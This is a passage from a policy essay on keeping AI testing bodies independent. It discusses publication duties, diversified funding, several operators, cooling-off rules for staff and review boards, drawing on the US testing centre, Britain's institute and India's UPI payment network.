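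An independent body does little good if nobody powerful listens to it, but problems start when the officials it advises also decide whether the public may see its findings. Britain's institute has been close to the prime minister and has kept publishing, although no law requires it to. By November, CAISSI had stopped publishing, and its allocation was still $10 million a year. A month was too short to judge whether the move would bring more money, but the public had already lost information.

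### Dependence that nobody planned

A few private companies can come to dominate a public network even when customers choose freely, as happened with UPI, India's payment network. Two private apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handled roughly 80% of UPI payments in 2025. In 2020 the operator, NPCI, announced a cap of 30% per app, but both were already above it. Enforcing the cap would have meant turning away customers who liked the apps. In December 2024 NPCI postponed the deadline for complying for a second time, to the end of 2026.

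Data Privacy Brasil's *The Global DPI Summit* warns that partnerships with private companies often lead to corporate capture of essential services. UPI's concentration is limited evidence of capture, because popularity alone can produce it. But once two companies carry most of the traffic, the operator would struggle without either of them, which gives both a strong position in any dispute over the rules. Common formats for AI tests would make it easier to switch between testing firms, but would not stop two firms from doing most of the testing.

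Competing UPI apps also share one operator, and on April 12, 2025, payments failed across many of them for hours. The Reserve Bank of India had invited companies to propose rival payment networks in 2020, but later put the plan on hold. The CVE catalogue of software flaws faced a similar risk in April 2025, when its only major funder nearly let the contract lapse.

Identity checks have shut out people who were entitled to help, even when nobody wanted to exclude them. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a new rule in the Indian state of Jharkhand that required people to verify their identity biometrically before collecting subsidised food. In a randomised experiment covering 15 million beneficiaries, the requirement alone did not reduce the diversion of food, but it cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an ID.

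A shared AI test could wrongly keep products off the market if hospitals or governments refused to buy anything that had not passed. A medical chatbot that answers in Yoruba, for example, might fail because the automatic grader handles Yoruba poorly. If 1,000 products took the test each year and 2% failed wrongly, 20 would lose customers, and a disproportionate share of those would probably come from small companies serving neglected languages. *India's AI Policy Landscape* argues that automated government systems often go from giving advice to making final decisions about access, because agencies adopt them to cut costs and human involvement. Companies would therefore need a quick way to appeal to a person who could order another test.

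### Matching safeguards to failures

| Failure | Safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officials change a testing body's leadership or purpose | A statute | The law may leave officials wide discretion |
| A funder threatens to withdraw | Guaranteed money from several sources | The body may become complacent |
| Officials halt reports | A duty to publish, with narrow exceptions | Reports may become bland |
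| One operator fails or gains too much power | Several operators on one standard | Most users may choose the same one |
| Staff favour a past or future employer | Cooling-off periods | Shared assumptions may remain |
| A test wrongly passes or fails a product | Outside review and appeals | Reviewers may have the same blind spots |

A statute helps prevent capture only if it governs key decisions, such as those about staffing and publication. In June the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would establish CAISSI in law. Transformer argues that this would help protect the centre from political influence and attract staff. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety work, so the site is sympathetic to stronger testing. But a law that only confirmed the centre's existence would not have kept Burns in the job or restarted the reports.

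Congress could give the director a fixed term and state who directs the staff. But courts may strike down limits on dismissing the director, given the Supreme Court decisions that worry the Federation of American Scientists. A duty to publish would be safer to rely on than a rule protecting one person, because it would bind whoever was in charge.

India's central government controls appointments to the Data Protection Board, but the country's data protection law includes safeguards. It calls the board independent and lets a separate tribunal overturn its orders. However, the law also lets the government exempt its own agencies from core duties. An AI testing law with a similar exemption could let the police or a welfare agency use a system that no outsider had checked.

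### Would more money make testers independent?

A testing body needs funders who cannot all withdraw for the same reason. According to Transformer, CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, all from the federal government: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. H.R. 9363 would raise CAISI's yearly funding to $20 million, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

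Suppose a testing body has an annual budget of $60 million. If one government pays all of it, that government can threaten to close the body. If four governments and a compulsory levy on developers each provide a fifth, losing one source would cost the body $12 million a year. A $30 million reserve would cover that loss for two and a half years, long enough to find another funder. The body could accept donated model credits up to a low limit for each company and buy the rest of its computing.

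Guaranteed funding protects a testing body that does poor work as well as one that offends people with accurate findings. Funders could agree to replace the management after a bad independent review but keep paying for the tests. Several governments may also disagree about priorities, and settling those disagreements would take staff time away from testing.

### A duty to publish

A duty to publish would be ineffective if it were loosely worded. In its AI plan, the administration told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", and Budd asked in his letter for publication "to the extent possible". Officials could justify the June pause under either phrase.

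A firmer rule could require the testing body to publish the model, test conditions and overall result of every test within 60 days. Officials could withhold real trade secrets and details that would help someone cause serious harm. They would have to give a written reason, and the exemption would expire after six months unless they renewed it. An outside reviewer with security clearance could overrule them. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director decides what to share, but an agency whose work depends on secrecy is poorly suited to decide alone what the public should know.

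Such a rule would have forced officials to break the law or disclose which reports they were withholding. It would also be better than relying on document requests, since Protect Democracy had to sue before it got an agreement and still didn't get key parts of the framework.

Officials could comply with a publication rule by publishing vague reports, so the rule should specify what the reports must contain. It should also cover both favourable and unfavourable results. A developer that disagreed with a report could publish a reply beside it, but could not delay the report indefinitely.

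### Several operators, and rules for their staff

A second operator limits the damage when the first stops work. Britain's institute kept publishing after CAISSI had stopped, so readers still had some government test results on advanced models. A second operator doesn't help if a developer withholds its model from both bodies, because then neither can test it.

Experience with UPI suggests setting any limit on market share early, before enforcing it would disrupt millions of users. A testing scheme that assigned tests to firms could cap each firm's share at 40% from the start, although some tests would then go to less experienced firms. The firms would also need to compare results regularly, or they might all make the same mistake in applying the shared standard.

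Cooling-off periods keep people from moving straight between a developer and the body that tests it, but they are expensive for a small profession. Suppose 25 of a centre's 100 specialists leave each year, and it pays each of them $200,000 to stay out of the industry for a year. That would cost $5 million a year, half of CAISSI's appropriation. An unpaid ban would save the money but discourage people from joining. It would also conflict with Kratsios's plan to recruit experts for "tours of duty", after which many would expect to return to private companies.

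A narrower rule would let people take any job but bar them from handling tests of a former employer's models for two years. It works better for ordinary staff than for a director, who may have to approve every report. A director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic would have to hand a deputy a large share of the centre's most important decisions.

Whatever the period, the rule should exist before anyone applies and should treat all developers alike. If the *Washington Post*'s sources are right, the objection to Burns concerned one company with which the administration was quarrelling, so the removal is hard to defend as a way to keep the industry at a distance. With a general rule, Burns and the department would have known beforehand what was allowed.

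### Who reviews the testers?

Letters from members of Congress put questions on the public record but do not compel answers. Khanna set a deadline of September 1, but as a member of the minority he could not issue a subpoena alone. A standing review board would be stronger if it could read drafts and logs without permission from the body it reviews.

A review board could test directly for political interference by comparing drafts with final reports. Suppose officials softened four of a year's 20 reports. A board that examined five at random would have a 72% chance of finding at least one. If it found one, it could examine the rest. To prevent any one institution from capturing the board, its members could be appointed by several, such as the legislature, a national science academy and partner governments. The board would still struggle to detect interference that took place before anyone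 wrote a draft, such as a decision not to test a particular model.

If the developer, a security team and the board each had two weeks to comment in turn, their reviews would delay a report by six weeks, which is a long time when leading developers release new models every few months. All three could review the report at the same time, and the testing body could warn people in immediate danger without waiting for any of them.

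Publication may also make developers less candid, as it can with incident reports. The testing body could keep interviews confidential while publishing test results. Where access is voluntary, however, a developer that dislikes publication can stop sharing its models. If a government requires the testing body to publish but doesn't give it a legal right of access, the body could end up with fewer tests to report.
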